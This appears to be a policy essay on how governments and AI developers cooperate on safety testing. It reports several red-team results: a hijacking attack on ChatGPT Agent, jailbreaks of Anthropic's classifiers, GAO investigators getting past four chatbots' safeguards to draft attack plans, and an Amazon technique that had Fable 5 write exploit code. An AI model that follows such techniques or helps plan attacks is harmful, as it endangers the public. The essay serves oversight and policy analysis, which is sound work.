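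The US centre tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the centre early access, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, but they attacked the product after its release. They found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined expertise in conventional security and in AI agents to develop an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The project is better evidence for the value of cooperation than for that of pre-release testing, because customers were already using the product.

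Anthropic's project concerned its constitutional classifiers, filters that detect attempts to bypass a model's protections. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both bodies tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic gave them models at every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but one attack revealed a problem that a patch would not have solved, so the company redesigned its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of vulnerability. At the time of publication, it was still using a more recent finding to improve its defences.

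All this fits Ostrom's idea of complementary inputs. Inside information made the testers' work more productive, and their findings improved safety only because the developers' engineers changed the product. The relationships also resemble the long-term ones Joshi and Moore described. OpenAI says its work with the UK institute wasn't tied to a particular launch, and argues that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off evaluations before deployment.

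It is less clear how much of this needed a state. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns, and work with private partners. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report flaws. Anthropic says bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge. But a private company could employ specialists too. The state's special advantage is its secret knowledge, and none of the flaws the two companies describe obviously required such knowledge to find. The nuclear classifier is better evidence that a state is irreplaceable than the dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

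### DualChem

The state can also produce tests jointly with a company other than the one being tested. Scale AI, which builds tests and testing tools, made a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the US centre. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts curated the questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

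Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgements of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such relationship.

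Scale presents the benchmark partly as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy on a question set is only indirect evidence of that. A model might give the right answer but explain it badly, or the novice might still fail in the lab. Finding out would require a human uplift study.

The division of labour is fairly clear. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had the capacity to build good evaluations, while the government had expertise in the risks and the power to bring people together. The government also chose the subject, chemistry. Scale had suggested when it announced the partnership in February 2025 that the tests might cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the choice of chemistry looks like real public control over the design.

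Scale's contribution is nevertheless closer to a substitute than a complement, because a state with enough money and chemists could have written 600 questions itself. In its announcement, the company argued on grounds of cost, saying that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and costly.

Designing tests with an outside company keeps the questions from most developers, but doesn't by itself ensure that the government sees the results. Under the 2025 plan, developers could take the jointly designed tests with Scale and then choose whether to share their results with the US centre. Scale also isn't wholly separate from the companies it tests, since Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025.

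### What a state can do without the developer

Two pieces of work from 2026 show that a state acting alone can learn a good deal, though less than it would with the developer's help. The developer's contribution is therefore not strictly necessary.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK institute and the US centre released a joint preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July. They tested the model when the public could already use it but could not yet download it. Their account, published by CAISI (2026), mentions no help from Moonshot.

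One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known vulnerability in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks as of June. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

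The other test was a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the evaluators concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

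The evaluators ran only selected tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They don't elaborate, but sending secret test material to somebody else's servers would be an obvious worry. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier open-weight Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. UK AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the tests it had used on other open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights, which TechInformed reports it later did.

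Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the state no longer needs most of the developer's help to test the model. But everyone else gets the weights at the same time, so it is too late to test before release, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Even the Kimi K3 assessment relied on some cooperation, though from other companies. To measure how far the model lagged, the evaluators compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so the American developers presumably helped. Without this comparison, the two governments could still have counted the steps Kimi K3 completed, but they would have found it harder to judge whether 17 was a lot.

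#### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four American AI systems in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the tests. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

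All four systems had some protections, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans, and consulted experts to check what they could safely check. GAO judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps.

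FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that GAO had no comparison with people working without a model, so it could not say how much the model had added. This is a serious limitation because an investigator with a search engine might have got almost as far, though the tests do show that the safeguards failed. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the four systems. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

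Unlike in the 2025 collaborations, GAO tested in secret, so the developers could not prepare and the investigators faced the live system with its bans and monitoring in place, as a criminal would. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had finished. OpenAI had predicted that monitoring would catch people attacking its biological safeguards. The late suspension suggests that such predictions need to be checked covertly, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's, since GAO tested other subjects and did not name the company.

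Because it worked from outside, GAO also could not tell why two companies removed parts of its investigators' chat histories. The removals could have been a safeguard or an error. The UK institute's testers, who could read the monitoring models' reasoning, would have had a much better chance of finding out.

Repair was also slower than in the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, where it took one business day. GAO tested in the spring and published its report on 18 November, by which time all four companies said they had improved their products. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company had verified this. Anthropic was still asking for details so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according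 to government report*.

A tester's time and ingenuity can partly replace the developer's help in finding holes in a public system's safeguards. But testing a closed model before release, or repairing it at any point, requires the developer, so neither of the simple formulas describes testing as a whole.

### Whether the analogy holds

The AI Security Institute says it works with developers both to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. Co-production suits the second purpose better, because a developer and a public tester both want to find and fix a weakness in a filter before an attacker finds it. Their interests are more likely to diverge over what the government learns. A company may be happy to repair a flaw but not want officials to conclude that its next model should be delayed.

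In Ostrom's sewer programme, the residents who laid the pipes risked flooding their own homes if they did it badly. A developer suffers less directly from a lax test. It gets a smoother launch straight away, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, perhaps years later and with no clear link to the test.

The literature includes examples of people co-producing a check on themselves. The Ghanaian union's members were the taxpayers. John Alford's *Engaging Public Sector Clients* (2009) counts people under a legal obligation, including taxpayers, among those who help produce public services. A taxpayer who fills in a return does much of the revenue office's work, which is efficient and mostly accurate. But a revenue office can audit the return and fine a taxpayer who lied, whereas the testing bodies have no comparable power over a developer that withholds a model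 or ignores a result. The tax analogy therefore supports joint testing only while the two sides agree.

Hospitals, banks and the wider public stand to gain most from a safer model, but they don't design the tests, run them or judge the results. Parks and colleagues could explain why consumers contributed to a service by noting that they received it. The developer's contribution to AI testing needs another explanation, such as free expertise, a better reputation or fear of legislation. The arrangement also meets Ostrom's conditions only in part. The inputs are often complementary and the law allows both sides to cooperate, but non-binding memoranda are a weak commitment, and a developer may lose its incentive to take part when a test threatens an important launch.

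These problems vary by stage. Joint delivery is the easiest to defend, since a closed model can't be tested before release without it. Joint design is riskier. Fenkell pointed out that models overfit to widely circulated tests, and for the same reason a developer that helps write a test shouldn't see the final questions. The developer can still contribute a lot, such as advice on how to get the best performance out of its model.

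Joint assessment is the hardest to reconcile with a credible check. When the 2025 collaborations became public, both NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for the details. The institute's favourable opinion of OpenAI's safeguards appears in OpenAI's post. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misreported it, and the institute linked to the post approvingly. But the companies decided which flaws to describe and how, and neither published a full list of what the testers found or what remained unfixed. The two governments wrote the assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 themselves, and it includes scores, sample sizes, margins of error and a note that they had run only selected tests. It is more exact than the companies' posts, even though the governments had far better access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

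The state and the developer can need each other to different degrees. Joshi and Moore expected power in co-production to be shared, but not necessarily equally. The UK institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5 before its release, but OpenAI could have released the model without the institute.

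## The view that developers hold the stronger hand

On this view, developers' freedom to launch without government testing explains most of the agreements' terms. A developer loses little if the testing stops, so it can insist on terms that require little of it, such as an unspecified notice period and no known duty to delay a launch. The view fits Britain's experience fairly well, but it fits the United States less well because the American government can put pressure on developers in ways unrelated to testing.

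### How bargaining power works

In "The Bargaining Problem" (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement that neither can impose on the other. His answer starts from each side's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if no agreement holds. Nash set four conditions for a reasonable division: it wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and stays the same if someone removes options that the parties would have rejected anyway. The only division that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

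Let T be the total value of cooperating, and let d_D and d_S be the disagreement payoffs of the developer and the state. If the two can divide T in any proportion, Nash's solution gives each its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

- Developer: d_D + ½(T − d_D − d_S)
- State: d_S + ½(T − d_D − d_S)

In an example with invented numbers, cooperation is worth 10 in total. Without it, the developer gets 6, because it can launch its model anyway, and the state gets 1, because it has to wait and test the public version. The surplus from cooperating is 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. Split equally, this gives each side an extra 1.5, so the developer ends up with 7.5 and the state with 2.5.

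The developer gets three times as much as the state, but both gain equally from the agreement. Unequal terms therefore don't show that the state would do better without an agreement. The state could get better terms by learning to test models without the developer's help, even if it never used that ability. If this raised its disagreement payoff from 1 to 3, the surplus would shrink to 1, and the developer would get 6.5 and the state 3.5.

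Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI testing, so the formula only suggests which side the terms should favor. The two sides also have no known payment to adjust, so they have to divide the gains through terms such as notice, depth of access and the right to publish, which are harder to split than money. The equal split assumes that delay hurts both sides equally. A more patient developer might take two-thirds of the surplus, for a division of 8 to 2.

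Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, in "The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling" (1986), separated what a party gets while the talks drag on from what it would get by leaving for good. Under their outside-option principle, a threat to leave counts only if leaving beats the deal on offer. Suppose the developer in the example gets 6 while the talks continue, but could also break them off and hire a private testing firm:

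| Value to the developer of leaving for good | Developer gets | State gets | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | The threat changes nothing |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | The state matches the outside option |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 | The developer leaves |

In the last case the state would have to accept 0.5 to keep the developer, but it can get 1 without a deal.

The existing agreements require so little of developers that leaving for good would rarely be worth the bad publicity, so governments have little reason to fear a threat to leave. A developer's power comes from being able to launch a single model without giving early access, or to give access late, while staying in the agreement. The reported cases of missing access appear to fit this pattern, and no developer is known to have renounced its agreement.

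### What each side can get elsewhere

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), helps to explain where the disagreement payoffs come from. Under this theory, organisations give in to outsiders' demands because they depend on those outsiders for something they need. The dependence is greater if the resource is important, the outsider has discretion over who gets it, and there are few other suppliers.

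#### Models

Testers need the unreleased model more than any other resource, and each one has a single supplier. Another company's model can sometimes replace it, depending on what the testers want to know. If they want to know how good AI has become at hacking, they may learn roughly the same thing from one leading model as from another. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, relied on this kind of argument in September 2026 after Anthropic had kept a model back. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and mentioned GPT-6 Astra. But testing Astra would not show whether the filters on an Anthropic model work.

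Britain is especially dependent because the leading developers are American companies or, in Google DeepMind's case, owned by one. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, acknowledged this in October 2026. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

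The 2023 talks are the best-documented case of the two sides bargaining over access. Rishi Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but TIME reports that officials had negotiated the wording without settling the technical details. When officials later asked for model weights and the companies refused, the officials gave way and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them, since the institute would have no work without access. TIME calls the episode an early lesson in which side held the power.

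The outside-option principle plausibly explains the companies' refusal to hand over the weights. Doing so would have harmed them so much that no deal looked better, so their threat to walk away was believable. But the officials turned out not to need the weights, so their giving up that demand is only weak evidence that they had less bargaining power. The companies also made a concession by agreeing not to log the institute's tests.

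#### Computing power

Computing power is a fairly small constraint on ordinary tests. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network cost $168. At that price a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which the UK institute can easily afford. The bigger problem is that the developer normally owns the machines, so it could limit how many requests the testers send or, without an agreement like the one on logs, watch what they do. A state could avoid this by running the model on its own hardware, but it would first need the weights if the model is closed. Training a frontier model of its own to study would almost certainly cost far more than either testing body has.

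#### Staff and pay

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and TIME reports that it hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These researchers presumably know what to ask their former employers for. But a developer can hire them back at a higher salary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, whom they regard as its most important asset. The US centre has a much smaller staff, so it has fewer people to rely on if a developer stops helping.

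Some expertise is hard to use outside an AI developer. Geoffrey Irving told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could take place only inside the companies.

#### Investment

The British government also wants things from these companies that have nothing to do with testing. TIME points out that the companies can expand or withdraw a local industry that ministers hope will bring growth. The memorandum with Google DeepMind covers engineers for government departments and research tools for British scientists, as well as access for the institute. A minister who demanded longer tests might put these other benefits at risk. Irving said that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

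### How long testers get

A developer chooses its own launch date and so largely decides how much testing can happen first. In the UK institute's pilot scheme, the light and standard tiers together took between two and four weeks. If the two sides spend a week of that arguing about access, the testers lose a week and the launch date doesn't change. Delay therefore hurts the testers more than the developer, which in Nash's terms gives the developer a larger share of the surplus.

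The companies and the institute were already arguing about the speed of testing in February 2024. China Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that people close to the companies had urged the institute to work faster and had pointed out that the companies were not legally required to change or delay a product because of its tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government tests before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said that testing was under way.

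Neither government routinely publishes how many days its testers had with each model. The clearest official figure is the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 order, though KEYT, a Californian television station, described that provision as a request to submit models 30 days before release.

The evidence for the UK institute is only indirect. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying in September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before public release "only last week". Taken literally, this means at least some of the testing took place within days of the launch, but it is unclear when the testing began. CEPA reports that the institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's original Mythos model within a week of the company's decision that the model was too dangerous to release. The institute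 can evidently produce results quickly, though it may have had the model for some time before that week.

### Models that British testers did not get early

#### The reports of 2024

In spring 2024, about six months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the report in its newsletter and concluded that only Google DeepMind had given this access. By then, Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center considered the most powerful publicly available model.

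Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US centre. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was working with the UK institute. According to second-hand accounts attributed to people at the institute and at one of the developers, Politico was wrong and others were sharing models too, but they could not discuss unreleased products. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. It is also unclear whether any company broke a promise, because the governments and companies never published the exact terms they agreed at Bletchley.

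Access improved later that year. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clegg's remark suggests one reason why a developer might act faster for the American government than for the British. The American government can do far more to help or harm an American company, whereas the company can get most of what the British testers offer from other testers.

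#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not answered questions about whether British or American government testers had seen the model, although it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. Google published a six-page model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests) about three weeks after the release.

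Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In late August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking them, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The lawmakers' letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), quotes promises to test models before deployment, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments were involved, if at all. The lawmakers also reject the idea that calling a publicly available model "experimental" excused the company.

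Google DeepMind had earlier told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. Around the time of the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts, including the evaluation firm Apollo Research. But the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

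The lawmakers' case is stronger on disclosure than on British access to models. The Seoul commitments left outside testing to each company's judgement. They also asked companies to share information with their home government if it was too sensitive to publish, and Google's home government is the United States. Google could therefore skip early British testing without clearly breaking its word, but its months of silence about government involvement are harder to reconcile with its promise of transparency. Google later gave the institute access to Gemini 3 before deployment. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, though there is no direct evidence.

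#### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, without first giving it to the UK institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and, if Politico was right, Claude 3 appear to contradict that claim.

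Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. It said in its launch announcement that only some American organisations could use the model, and the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time that nobody outside the United States had access. Anthropic also said it was working with the American government to extend access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

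Three weeks later, news came that the White House wanted American agencies to review new models before the institute saw them. Kelly also reports that an American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". If the policy was already in force on 1 September, the case of Mythos 5.1 is evidence of the American state's power over Anthropic rather than Anthropic's power over Britain. The UK institute's tests of Astra before its launch don't rule this out, because American agencies could have reviewed Astra first. Either way, the British government had no way to get Mythos 5.1.

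Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start" and thought a British AI strategy that relied on the testing body beyond the next two years would not be serious. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about the precedent because he thought the UK institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. By his reasoning, withholding a model from British testers makes testing worse overall, even if American testers still see it.

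### Developers with no known agreement

Meta and Amazon are missing from the agreements that the US centre has announced, even though Clegg had described the centre as Meta's main partner. CEPA lists British agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its list omits Meta, Amazon Web Services, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, which all joined the Bletchley arrangement, and xAI, which did not. Some of these companies may have unpublished agreements, and Narayan refused to say whether Meta or xAI had given early access. Neither the US centre nor its British counterpart seems to have a public agreement with a Chinese developer.

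The August framework may also leave a gap by offering no review for models whose weights are published. White House officials told leading AI companies at a meeting that the government planned to review only closed models, according to three of the four sources in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

### What developers get from the state

On the argument so far, a developer is in a strong position without an agreement. That position would be weaker if launching without government testers hurt the developer. A developer can't simply turn to a private firm for classified knowledge of the kind behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but it can turn to another government. An American developer's own government has at least as many secrets as Britain's.

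Credibility also matters to a company whose customers include banks and governments. OpenAI mentioned the UK institute's tests in the documents accompanying the launch of o1, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a missing test can embarrass a developer, but the lawmakers took five months to write their letter, and the model was on the market throughout.

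Cooperation may also protect developers against harsher rules. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the companies building the most powerful models. Ministers have a reason to delay it when developers share their models voluntarily, and campaigners can use any refusal to argue for it. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026, the institute still had no legal power to demand a model. Each year without legislation makes the protection that cooperation offers less valuable to developers.

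A large market can give a state another source of bargaining power, because a company that wants customers there has to deal with its government. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* shows that companies can also use the market as leverage, by delaying or withholding releases. Meta did this with about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of any company that GovAI studied. Such delays have become rarer, however, and GovAI found none affecting a public release in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this may be because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to sell everywhere, which would make them more reluctant to lose a market. Even so, the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5, and it began testing that model only after Anthropic had released a newer one. Britain has a smaller market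 than the EU, and its memorandum with Google DeepMind excludes government contracts from the deal.

Security powers can work much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In the invented example, the developer's 6 depended on being able to launch its model with or without a state agreement, and an American developer could no longer be sure of that.

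## The view that the state holds the stronger hand

On this view, developers cooperate with government testers because the state can hurt them badly if they refuse. The written agreements require little of developers, but the government that signs them can also restrict exports, stop buying from a company, or propose new laws. The view fits the United States much better than Britain, whose government has no comparable power over American developers.

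### The shadow of hierarchy

"The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance" (2008), by the political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl, examines voluntary and self-regulatory arrangements, with particular attention to legislators' threats to pass an unwelcome law unless companies change their behaviour. The phrase "shadow of hierarchy" comes from Fritz Scharpf, who used it for negotiations in which everyone knows that the state could impose its own solution. The idea is hard to test because the state may never need to act, and companies may sign the same agreement whether they fear a law or want to serve the public.

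One can write a developer's reasoning as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the state intervenes if the developer refuses to cooperate, q the chance that it intervenes anyway if the developer cooperates, L the loss from an intervention, and c the cost of cooperating. Cooperation pays if

(p − q) × L > c.

If an intervention would cost a company 6 and cooperation costs it 1, the company is better off cooperating as long as that lowers the chance of intervention by more than one in six. A high p isn't enough, because the company has no reason to cooperate if the state is just as likely to punish it either way.

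The theory implies that developers will be most forthcoming with governments that can plausibly give them orders. British ministers have talked about binding rules for years without passing any, so a developer probably puts p quite low for Britain. The US Congress hasn't passed a testing law either, but the executive already has powers over exports and federal purchasing that it can use without new legislation.

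### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a multinational company loses bargaining power to a host government after it invests. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can go elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a profitable mine, it can't move the mine, and the risk that justified those terms is gone. The government can then demand higher taxes or a share of the business.

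The pattern is weaker in some other industries. In a 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found no built-in tendency for companies' bargaining positions to weaken as they did in mining and oil. A company with fast-changing technology can keep its position because the host government wants the next product as well as the current one.

A data centre, like a mine, stays where the company built it and depends on local electricity and permits, so the host government's bargaining position should improve as the company invests more in it. But a model consists of files that its developer can copy to machines in another country, so by Vernon's reasoning a government should gain much less bargaining power over the model than over the data centre. The developer will also have another model in a few months, which makes it more like Kobrin's manufacturers than a copper company.

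Moving a model abroad is technically easy but may be illegal, because export controls apply to it. The American developers also have headquarters, staff and investors in the United States. Vernon was writing about foreign companies and their hosts, whereas the US government is these developers' home government, which makes leaving much harder. Britain is closer to the host in his theory. A promised investment helps the developer in talks with British ministers, and would help the ministers only once the developer had built something.

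### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

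According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials raised no objections when Anthropic announced the planned release.

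At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Bloomberg had seen a copy. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees. It also included foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic responded to the order by disabling both models for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

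#### The alleged weakness

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the allegation was that a jailbreak gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos.

Anthropic disputed this from the start. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. By the end of the month the company had tested a range of models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities.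 Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If those results are right, they rebut most of the allegation, because a jailbreak is dangerous only to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome. A jailbreak that extracts harmless help might also be a first step towards extracting something worse. Administration officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct and maintained that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

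It is unclear who in the government checked the report before Lutnick acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of the US centre.

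If the centre did supply the evaluation, then voluntary testing can produce the grounds for an order against a developer, and developers might reasonably become more careful about what they show the centre. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That opinion would be a strange basis for a ban, though the centre could have reached it after 12 June.

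#### Partial access and the end of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the licence requirement again if circumstances changed.

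He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In an explanation quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the technology would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

The main technical change that Anthropic has described is a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding. It works the same way for users of every nationality, although the order was about nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to address access by foreign nationals, and foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. The nationality rule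 therefore looks like a way to get the model off the market while the two sides negotiated its safeguards, and export law was probably the quickest tool available for that.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, and Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reproduces its wording. Anthropic agreed:

- to detect and address security risks from the models proactively;
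- to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

"Future models" is probably the most valuable phrase for the government. The commitment in the letter of 26 June covered only the two models under control, and four days later it extended to future ones. But the quoted terms are vague, with no notice period and no promise to wait for approval. A company can also work diligently with officials while disagreeing with them.

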